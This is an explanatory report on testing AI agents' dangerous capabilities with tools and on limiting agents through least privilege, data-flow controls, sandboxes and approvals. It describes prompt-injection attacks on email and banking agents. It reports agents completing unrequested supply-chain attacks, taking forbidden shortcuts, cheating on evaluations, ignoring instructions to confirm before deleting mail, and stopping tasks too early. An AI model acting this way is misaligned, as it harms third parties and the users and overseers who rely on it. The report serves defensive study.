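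For some tests, OpenAI also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, so that testers don't mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

### Why a test should include tools

One premise of the argument for testing with tools is that release decisions depend on capability tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sorts models into levels such as High and Critical and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels.

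Another premise is that tools can change the results, as search did for Gemini 3 Pro on AgentVista.

Users can add tools after the developer tests a model. Anyone who builds on the model through its API can connect it to MCP servers that didn't exist at the time of the test.

If s(T) is a model's score with a set of tools T, then safety depends on the highest score that any realistic set would produce, but a test measures only one set:

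max s(T) ≥ s(T<sub>tested</sub>)

Suppose a developer holds back any model that scores 60% or more on a test of attack skills. It tests a model without tools and releases it because it scores 45%. If the model would score 65% with a code interpreter, the developer has released a model that it should have held back under its own rule.

A test without tools can understate a model's risk, and by how much depends largely on how the model is released. If a company publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can attach any tool, and the company can't take the model back. If the company offers the model only through its own app, it controls which tools the model can call, although users can still copy code out of the chat and run it by hand.

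### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day

The harness can change a score even when the tools stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, its developer published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks them down by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

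| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap between the harnesses is about 36 points. Astra did far better with the second harness and no reasoning effort than with the first harness and maximum effort.

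The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in context management, which is what the model keeps from earlier in the game. The adapter adds no new tool. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue.

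OpenAI had found a similar effect that July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

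ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it puts every company's models under the same conditions, which makes it fairer for ranking them. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. It has an interest in higher scores, but its setup is better for testing dangerous capabilities because a determined attacker would use whichever harness works best. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading, as in the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra still led by a very large margin, 62.7% to 7.8%.

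ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that did add a tool, a sandbox for running code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them directly with those of its human players, who had no code interpreter.

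### AISI's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests whether agents can break into simulated company networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's network attack test, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of that model and for GPT-5.5. In December, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

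| Network | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the April version and, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, two of ten for GPT-5.5 in an earlier AISI report. With so few attempts, the difference between the two Mythos versions could be chance. But the newer one also completed Cooling Tower, which the April version had failed to do, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. AISI concludes that a later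 version of the same model can change its estimates, just as a new release can.

On The Last Ones, AISI told the models to attack, gave them access to the network and let them use up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. The network had no active defenders, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

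Credit for these results can't be divided between the model and its tools, because an agent without network access would score zero.

AISI uses a tighter setup to track progress over time. For a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness. It acknowledges that the results understate what models can do, but without the cap the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a trend. Estimating the danger of any one model calls for a more generous setup.

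Zero Energy was closer to a real company network but still simplified. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that internet access was off and that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models still had no login credentials.

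The two Astra models also built or repaired tools for themselves as they worked. A list of the tools in a test may therefore leave out some that mattered, because an agent that can write code can make more.

### Astra's unrequested attacks

Tests with tools can also measure how often an agent attacks without being asked. Before Astra's release, AISI put it in a simulation and watched for supply-chain attacks on software outside the scope of its task. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The first two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, though other totals are possible.

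AISI had switched off OpenAI's classifiers, which screen for harmful cyber activity and are designed to block this behaviour. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that the environment was simulated.

*Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, describes tests in which OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks alongside a tempting shortcut, breaking into the surrounding security systems. Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI based this test on the Hugging Face incident, and it later added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

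The two findings are compatible. AISI counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as a willingness to attack, and Astra is much more skilled than Sol. The environments also differed. A model that has learned to leave one kind of target alone may not recognise another as off limits, so neither percentage is Astra's general rate of misbehaviour.

### Objections to testing with every tool

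A developer can't test every set of tools, because there are too many combinations and new tools appear every day. But most sets differ little in what they let a model do, so a tester can cover a great deal with a code interpreter, a command line and a browser, plus the specialist programs that an expert in the field would use. In one of OpenAI's biological tests, for instance, Astra had Python, standard programs for analysing genetic sequences and several AI models trained on biological data.

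General tools can also make up for missing specialist ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether agents could rebuild biological AI models from published papers. According to OpenAI's system card, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the original models' performance, while Sol reached 69% on the same six tasks. AISI has investigated the same ability because it affects whether restricting access to biological tools still works.

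Tools also sometimes lower scores. Qwen2.5-VL did worse on image questions when it had a cropping tool it hadn't been trained to use, and a badly chosen set of tools might make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers can address this by running the test with and without tools and using the higher score. Because both scores are uncertain, taking the higher one slightly exaggerates the model's ability, but in a safety test overestimating ability is better than underestimating it.

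Tools can also raise a model's score without making it better at the skill being tested. In a protein test, OpenAI didn't tell the model that exactly one of five candidates was correct, but some early versions of Astra worked it out from a label in the computer environment containing the phrase "single_true". This was one reason OpenAI retired the test. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers have to read the step-by-step records of the model's actions to tell whether a high score reflects a dangerous skill or a leak in the test.

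The objection that a test with every tool available doesn't match any real deployment is harder to dismiss. AISI disabled safeguards and left out human defenders, and few criminals have such favourable conditions. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned that the Zero Energy results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Epoch AI notes a related argument from sceptics that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release didn't lead to a catastrophe.

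A test with generous tool access estimates the most a model could do. Developers also need a separate test of the product they will sell, with its usual tools and safeguards. A reassuring result from this second test holds only while the safeguards work. The lack of a catastrophe since GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities, since safeguards, defenders or a shortage of capable attackers could each explain it.

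Realistic tools can make the test itself dangerous. OpenAI explains that in one evaluation AISI turned on live internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents then took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Zero Energy avoided that danger by keeping the internet off, which made the test somewhat less realistic.

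### Safety margins and retesting

A developer can allow for untested tools with a safety margin, releasing a model only if

s(T<sub>tested</sub>) + m < θ

where θ is the danger threshold and m is the margin. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 60% and a score of 45% without tools, a margin of 10 points would still let the model through, but a margin of 20 would stop it.

The right margin is very hard to choose. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness changed a model's score by 36 points at maximum effort. A margin that large would reject any model scoring 24% or more in the example, including many that no tool would make dangerous. Margins suit small, gradual improvements, such as better prompts, but a major new tool calls for another test.

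Retesting works best for tools that the developer adds. On 29 September, OpenAI launched *dots*, always-on agents that run on Astra, and added an appendix about them to Astra's system card. A customer may connect Astra to private laboratory software without telling anyone. OpenAI could still see the tool's schema in the requests to its servers, but the developer of a model with published weights would see nothing. For those models, the test before release has to include the most powerful tools, because retesting after release may not be useful.

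### How Astra's Critical rating restricted access

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In its plain-language summary, OpenAI adds that the model can do this "with the right tools and access", so a developer can't avoid the rating just by selling the model without those tools.

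In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra might reach the Critical level. It then paused any internal work with the model if that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating, the first for any of its models.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that training data inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded with a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

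Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by Irregular, found large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges, but Astra solved none in the top category, "Elite". The Critical rating is a judgement that Astra has passed a certain level of danger, and doesn't mean it can break into every system.

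The rating led OpenAI to restrict what most users can do with Astra, but it didn't keep the model from the public. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access within days to paying ChatGPT users and to developers through the API. Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and customers of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, were to follow.

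Two customers can therefore use the same model and get very different help. For ordinary users, the limits depend on Astra's refusal training, backed by classifiers and monitoring. On OpenAI's set of prompts written to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's published attack scores for Astra came from the Daybreak Blue configuration, so if the safeguards work, the scores overstate what an ordinary customer can get.

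OpenAI has since applied tighter limits to a more specialised model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, also has a Critical rating. Only vetted customers can use it, and by default their API requests must come from approved networks.

### Tools in EU law and developers' frameworks

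The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including duties to evaluate the models and reduce the risks. Annex XIII lists the criteria for deciding which models fall into this group, including the kinds of input and output a model handles and the results of capability evaluations. These evaluations should take account of the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The annex doesn't specify whether those tools are only the developer's own or also include tools that users might add.

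The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, is more specific. Its chapter on safety and security lists access to tools among the possible sources of systemic risk. The code says evaluators should match the tools and harness that the developer expects people to use, as well as the methods that likely attackers could apply. It calls for a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment. It also lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that can oblige a company to update its report on a model.

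Developers' frameworks use different triggers for retesting. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as major new features, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. A powerful new tool could qualify, but OpenAI decides whether it does. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for checking whether a new full assessment was necessary once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. Such a schedule can catch the gradual effect of many small changes to tools and harnesses, none of which would count as a major feature, but the check may come months too late for a single tool that makes a large difference at once.

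## Limiting tools, credentials and network access

Some limits on an agent hold even if the model misreads an image, obeys a stranger's instruction or chooses badly, because software outside the model enforces them. An assistant with no payment tool and no credential for the bank can't make a payment. Telling the model never to send money to strangers gives no such guarantee. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its user's machine, and three similar agents. All four give the model instructions in text files, which usually include some security advice, but anything the model reads later can override that advice.

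### Five limits on one refund

Suppose a user asks an assistant to refund $10 that a friend has just sent them. The bank offers tools for reading transactions, sending money, changing the account's address and changing standing orders. Least privilege can apply to this task at five levels:

| Level | Limit for the refund | What the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the model can see | Reading transactions and sending money | Changes to the address or standing orders |
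| Tools for the current step | Reading only, until the assistant has found the friend's payment | A payment before the assistant knows whom to pay |
| Arguments | Exactly $10, to the account that sent it | A different amount or recipient |
| Data returned | Recent transactions only | Exposure of years of spending |
| Access a sub-agent inherits | Reading only, if it just looks up the payment | A payment by the sub-agent |

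Limits on arguments matter most here because the task requires the payment tool. But they apply to one call at a time, so an agent allowed to refund $10 could do it 100 times unless something also limits the total. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the two main gaps in current designs are limits on the combined effect of many calls and enforcement at the moment of the call.

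An assistant's credentials need limits as well as its tool list, because a code interpreter with the right token can make a payment without the payment tool. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares a broad token with tokens that list the permitted actions and resources. The service checks this list before it runs a call. One version also ties the token to a private key, so someone who copies the token can't use it without the key. That version passed all eight of its prepared tests, including one with a stolen token. But the researchers wrote each task's permissions by hand, and a working assistant would need software to derive them from the user's request.

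### Narrowing the tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a system from Fujitsu's European and Indian research laboratories, changes which tools an agent can use as it works. Before deployment, it lists the agent's tools from the agent's code and runs the agent to check that each tool exists and works as described. By default, it labels tools that make lasting changes outside the agent as high-risk and read-only tools as low-risk.

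During a task, the model proposes its next calls and AgenTRIM adjusts the tool list:

- If every proposed tool is low-risk, the model keeps all its low-risk tools.
- If every proposed tool is high-risk, it gets only the ones it proposed.
- If the proposal mixes both kinds, it gets only the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait.

An assistant that proposes to look up the friend's transaction and send the $10 in one step would therefore do the lookup first.

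This filter can't stop an attack by itself. A model that has obeyed a stranger's instruction can propose a payment, and the rules then allow the tool it requested. AgenTRIM relies on a second language model to approve or reject each high-risk call. This judge receives a short summary of the task's progress and none of the agent's reasoning. The summary draws on tool results, so hostile text might still influence the judge. When Betser and colleagues removed the judge, more attacks succeeded. AgenTRIM's protection therefore depends partly on a model's decisions.

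Its default labels would also let a tool that opens web pages run without the judge's approval, because the tool only reads and so counts as low-risk. But an agent can leak a contract by adding its text to a web address, as in the earlier mail example. A developer would have to relabel the tool as high-risk to close this gap.

Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. It also has 629 variants of these tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. Fewer attacks succeeded against AgenTRIM than against any of AgentDojo's four built-in defences, and the agent completed more tasks with AgenTRIM than without it.

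A low attack success rate may partly reflect the model's own resistance to the attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes limits on the authority that agents pass to one another, excludes this resistance from its test by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The test then measures only the limits, as if the attacker had already manipulated the model into making the call.

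Another AgenTRIM experiment included actions that required a safety tool to run alongside them. Across 1,000 requests, when the safety tools were missing, the ordinary agent broke this rule every time it acted. AgenTRIM never broke it, because it withheld the actions that needed those tools.

### Checking each call against the request

Many websites let other software act for a user through a standard called OAuth. Its permissions usually cover a type of action, such as making transfers, without fixing the amount or the recipient. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a replacement called PAuth, which derives the permitted arguments from the user's request. The $10 refund is adapted from one of their test tasks, and PAuth handles it as follows:

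1. The user signs the text of the request, and the bank receives it.
2. A language model at the bank translates the request into a short program. It sees the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no web pages or messages.
3. Ordinary software turns the program into rules. The rule for the refund looks through the ten most recent transactions for an incoming payment of $10 and permits a payment of exactly $10 to its sender.
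4. The agent looks up the transactions, and the bank signs the result.
5. The agent asks to make the payment, with the signed result attached. The bank works out the recipient and amount for itself and compares them with the agent's.

If the agent tries to pay somebody else because of a stranger's message, the recipient won't match and the bank asks the user. The same method works for amounts that nobody knows in advance. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from an account at another bank. If the card company signs a balance of $1,200, the bank accepts a payment of $300 but asks the user about one of $301.

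PAuth uses a language model only for the translation, which happens before any outside content arrives. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation will nearly always block a legitimate call, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's amount and account number by accident. But a rule can also allow more than the user requested. The refund rule does not check that the $10 came from a friend, so the money could go to the wrong person if someone else had just sent the same amount.

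The researchers tested PAuth on 634 calls that they had written themselves to depart from the user's task, for instance by changing a recipient, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked them all on two platforms. When a call is blocked, the user gets a question, so the final protection depends on the user's answer.

Adoption would be harder than the test suggests. The bank has to install PAuth, or an organisation has to run a trusted intermediary that holds the user's credentials. Every service involved sees the full text of the request, including parts that concern other services. Each service still has to prevent an agent from replaying an approved call in a different session.

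### Putting a price on access

Within its limits, an agent can still choose a more powerful tool than it needs. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", which makes extra access cost something and shows the model the price. The agent starts with a small amount of access. It can lease more for a short time from a budget that refills slowly, up to a maximum set by its owner. At any moment, the extra access costs

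ρ = s × Σ h<sub>g</sub>w<sub>g</sub>

units per minute. For each lease g, w<sub>g</sub> is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and h<sub>g</sub> starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s depends on how many of three properties the session has: untrusted content, private data and a way to send information out or change something. It is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would add the third.

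In the proposal's example, a coding agent repairs a public project after reading comments from strangers. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Holding read and write access together uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute, because writing to a public project also sends information out. If the agent reads for six minutes and then adds write access for another six, it uses 93 units, including a small extra amount for the repeated request. Leasing both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

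The same example includes an attack in which a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the system prevents the leak by blocking publication regardless of budget. The budget only limits how much access the agent can hold and for how long, which offers little protection because copying a file takes seconds. These numbers come from a short simulation with values chosen for illustration, so they don't show that the idea works.

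The proposal assumes that models will respond to visible prices. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, using 544 scenarios from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). Each scenario offers three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job. In one, the agent must record an employee's new manager, and can either use the personnel system or write directly to the database, which skips the usual checks. Every standard tool fails on the first call and works on the second.

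The researchers added a privilege label and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. Of the eight models they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B responded most strongly to the labels:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones | Finished without any powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Cost labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 39.5% |
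| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. In one scenario, the model tried each standard tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool, although retrying any standard tool would have worked. The instruction probably helped more because it advised the model to retry at the same level. Even with both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios. The experiment did not enforce the prices, so labels and instructions are best treated as an easy addition to enforced limits.

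Caution can leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool too early, but without extra help it finished only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried the three standard tools once, reported the errors and stopped.

### Keeping untrusted data away from sensitive calls

Data-flow rules limit what a piece of information can influence. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft consider a user who asks an agent to send their manager a summary of recent emails about a project. One email contains a prompt injection, an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

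A simple rule would label the user's request as trusted and the emails as untrusted, and treat anything that mixes the two as untrusted. Once the model has read the emails, all its later decisions count as untrusted, so the harness refuses to send any mail. This stops the attack, but it also keeps the summary from reaching the manager.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps the emails out of the planning model's input. With a policy that allows untrusted text in the body of a message, the task would run roughly like this:

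1. The planning model reads the user's request and calls the tool that fetches the emails.
2. FIDES stores the emails under a variable name and shows the planning model only that name.
3. The planning model asks another model, which has no tools, to summarise the stored emails. FIDES stores the summary under a new name and labels it untrusted.
4. The planning model calls the email tool with the manager's address and the name of the summary.
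5. FIDES checks the labels. The address and the decision to send came from trusted data, so it inserts the summary and lets the call run.

The planted instruction can't change the recipient or add another message, but it may still distort the summary, so the manager could receive a misleading report.

FIDES also tracks who may read each piece of data. When it combines several documents, only people who may read all of them may read the result. For example, if the user, the manager and a colleague may read one email, and only the user and the manager may read another, then

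{user, manager, colleague} ∩ {user, manager} = {user, manager}

and the summary can go to the manager. If the search also picks up an email that the manager isn't allowed to read, the same calculation excludes the manager, and a policy based on these labels would block the summary. The block would be correct under the rule, though the user may have considered that email harmless.

Hiding data works well when the steps are the same whatever the data contain. It is harder when a user asks the agent to complete today's items in a to-do list, because the agent has to read the items to know what to do. FIDES can have the model without tools answer in a fixed form, such as a date or a yes or no, which leaves little room for an instruction. But a free-text item may need to go to the planning model itself, and the stricter rule applies from then on.

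With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Attacks worked against all the planners tested, including FIDES, when the policy checks were off, so hiding the data is not enough by itself. Hiding the data also slightly reduced the agent's performance, so that with the checks off it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent. With the checks on, it completed 8% more than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, presumably because the rules blocked the basic agent more often. Both models are now old, and a newer one might lose less performance from the extra complexity.

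CaMeL, a related system, goes further by having one model write the whole plan as a program before any untrusted data arrives. Its software then tracks where each value came from and checks every call. Papers differ on how much this reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. Betser and colleagues, who were promoting a competing system, describe its task success as very low. They copied the rival systems' results from the original papers, which makes direct comparison difficult. An agent using CaMeL could also perform only modestly worse than the same agent without it and still be well behind other systems.

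### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can access, whichever tool the model calls. The code typically runs in a separate virtual machine or container that holds only the files for the task, and a gateway allows network requests only to approved addresses. The user's passwords are kept outside the sandbox. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that a sandbox limits the damage from an attack but can't prevent prompt injection. An agent that follows an attacker's instruction can still use anything inside the sandbox to carry it out.

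Sandboxes are especially useful for agents that install other people's software. For example, OpenClaw users can add "skills", which are packages of instructions that may include programs. In February 2026, the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills.

The sandbox has to be out of the agent's control. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that restricts access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-handling code could also interfere with the restriction. This was true even of NemoClaw, Nvidia's attempt to run OpenClaw inside a secure environment. Operating systems have long separated these jobs, and Pirch and colleagues conclude that the same techniques would fix many of the agents' weaknesses.

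Network limits are simplest when a task needs no live connection. A developer can copy the necessary documents and software packages into the sandbox and then cut off the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy. For the refund, however, the agent has to reach the bank. Once the gateway allows that connection, it can't control the amount or the recipient, so the bank has to check both.

Data can also leak through an approved site. A gateway that allowed only GitHub would not have stopped the GitHub leak described earlier, because the agent published the private repositories there.

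Research on the open web is even harder to restrict because nobody can list the useful sites in advance. A gateway could block sites that the agent has no reason to visit, but the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent got into would have looked relevant to its research. OpenAI has since introduced live monitoring, which should reveal such a breach sooner but doesn't limit which sites the agent can reach.

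Developers also need to check that a network limit is actually in place. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations from machines that Anthropic believed were offline. Trying to reach an outside address from each machine before the exercise would have revealed the mistake. This test is more reliable than a prompt or a contractor's description of the environment.

### Limits on an agent that works through a screen

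Most of these methods rely on each tool doing one recognisable thing, which isn't true of computer use. Hiding unnecessary tools achieves nothing when a single tool does all the clicking and typing. AgenTRIM's default labels would make that tool high-risk because a click can change something, so the judge would have to approve every click.

PAuth has a similar problem because it compares the arguments of a named call with signed results from earlier calls. If an agent makes the $10 refund through the bank's ordinary website, it fills in a form and clicks a button, and its clicks carry no signed results. The bank would have to build an equivalent check into the website.

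Data-flow rules are hard to apply to screenshots. A single screenshot may show the user's own settings beside a stranger's message, and if the whole image gets the lowest trust label, every later action counts as untrusted. Secure-CUA's masking, described earlier, is one way to avoid this.

Limits on the account work much better, because the service enforces them no matter how the agent connects. A user could give the agent a separate bank account with a daily payment limit of $20. Mistaken refunds would then cost at most $20 a day, whether the agent used a named tool, a script or the website. A company could give its agent a login that can view customer records but can't edit them. The agent should work in a fresh browser profile, since the user's normal one may be logged in to email, shops and other accounts the agent doesn't need for the refund.

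### What tight limits cost

People use agents largely to avoid spelling out every step. The strictest limits require them to do that work again, and some developers accept this. In interviews with 35 developers for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), eight described restricting which tools their agents could use or how the agents could use them. One had replaced an adaptable agent with a fixed workflow.

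PAuth's tests show how often a precise limit interrupts ordinary requests. With the original wording, 71 of 100 tasks ran without interrupting the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to another document, as in a request to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels". After the researchers rewrote those requests in full, all 100 ran without interruption. In practice the agent would propose the new wording and the user would have to check it. If the colleague's address came from a forged message, the user would have to notice. That is still less work than approving each call, since 44 of the tasks needed at least three calls.

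The effect on completed tasks depends on who chooses the tools, and how. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares two simple limits on 76 AgentDojo tasks:

| Limit | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| A language model selects the tools for the task | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| A list of permitted tools | 9.6% | 60.1% |

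The model's selection left performance on ordinary tasks unchanged. The permitted list appears to do worse on both measures, but the margins of error overlap, and its figures come from replaying recorded runs. A replay counts a task as failed as soon as the list blocks a call, whereas a live agent might have found another permitted way to finish the task or carry out the attack. The replay therefore probably overstates both how much the list reduces performance on ordinary tasks and how much it protects against attacks.

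Limits that run extra models also slow agents down. An agent with AgenTRIM took about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected one and cost twice as much. Betser and colleagues report that CaMeL and another defence, AgentArmor, took between three and nine times as long. PAuth uses a language model only once per task at each service, and it cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model.

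Somebody also has to set up the limits. *Bounded Agents* needed separate action classifications, combination rules and keywords for each of its four AgentDojo domains. A mistake in such rules can block legitimate work or leave a security gap that nobody notices.

For the refund, tight limits are well worth these drawbacks. The amount is known, the recipient is in the bank's records, and a wrong payment may be hard to recover. Someone researching an unfamiliar subject can't specify the sites or the number of searches in advance, so a strict list would hinder them much more. A sensible compromise is to leave access to public web pages fairly open and reserve the tightest checks for payments, messages and changes to records. This is less safe when the agent also holds private data, because even opening a web page can send some of that data out.

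## Approving actions while the model works

Limits on tools and credentials can't settle every case in advance. An assistant that is allowed to send messages can still send one that its user would have stopped. The harness can therefore hold a proposed call until the user, a fixed rule, or a second model (the reviewing model) allows or blocks it.

As with limits on tools, instructing the model to ask for approval is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

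| Who decides | What they have to go on | Cost | How the decision goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Their own intentions, plus whatever the prompt shows | Time and attention for each request | The user approves without reading, or can't tell from the prompt what will happen |
| A fixed rule | The tool's name, its arguments and any records the software keeps | Somebody has to write the rule and keep it up to date | A case comes up that the rule's author didn't expect |
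| A reviewing model | Usually the user's request and the proposed call | Extra computing and delay | The model misjudges the call, and may judge the same call differently next time |

Most products mix these. An "always allow" button, for example, turns one decision by the user into a fixed rule for later calls.

### What "Allow Always" allowed

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's new personal agent, handle messages about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a buyer's offer, sent him Robb's address and arranged for him to collect the keyboard that evening. According to Robb's screenshots, described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27 the buyer received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available, and he left 11 minutes later. Bot Mutiny's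 *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, adds that Robb hadn't known about the buyer, the deal or the visit.

Robb first said that he had never agreed to any of this. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, he then went through the records with Meta and remembered that Muse had asked during setup for permission to message buyers, either once or permanently, and that he had clicked "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that contained the pickup address he had entered himself. He had expected Muse to check with him again before accepting a particular offer.

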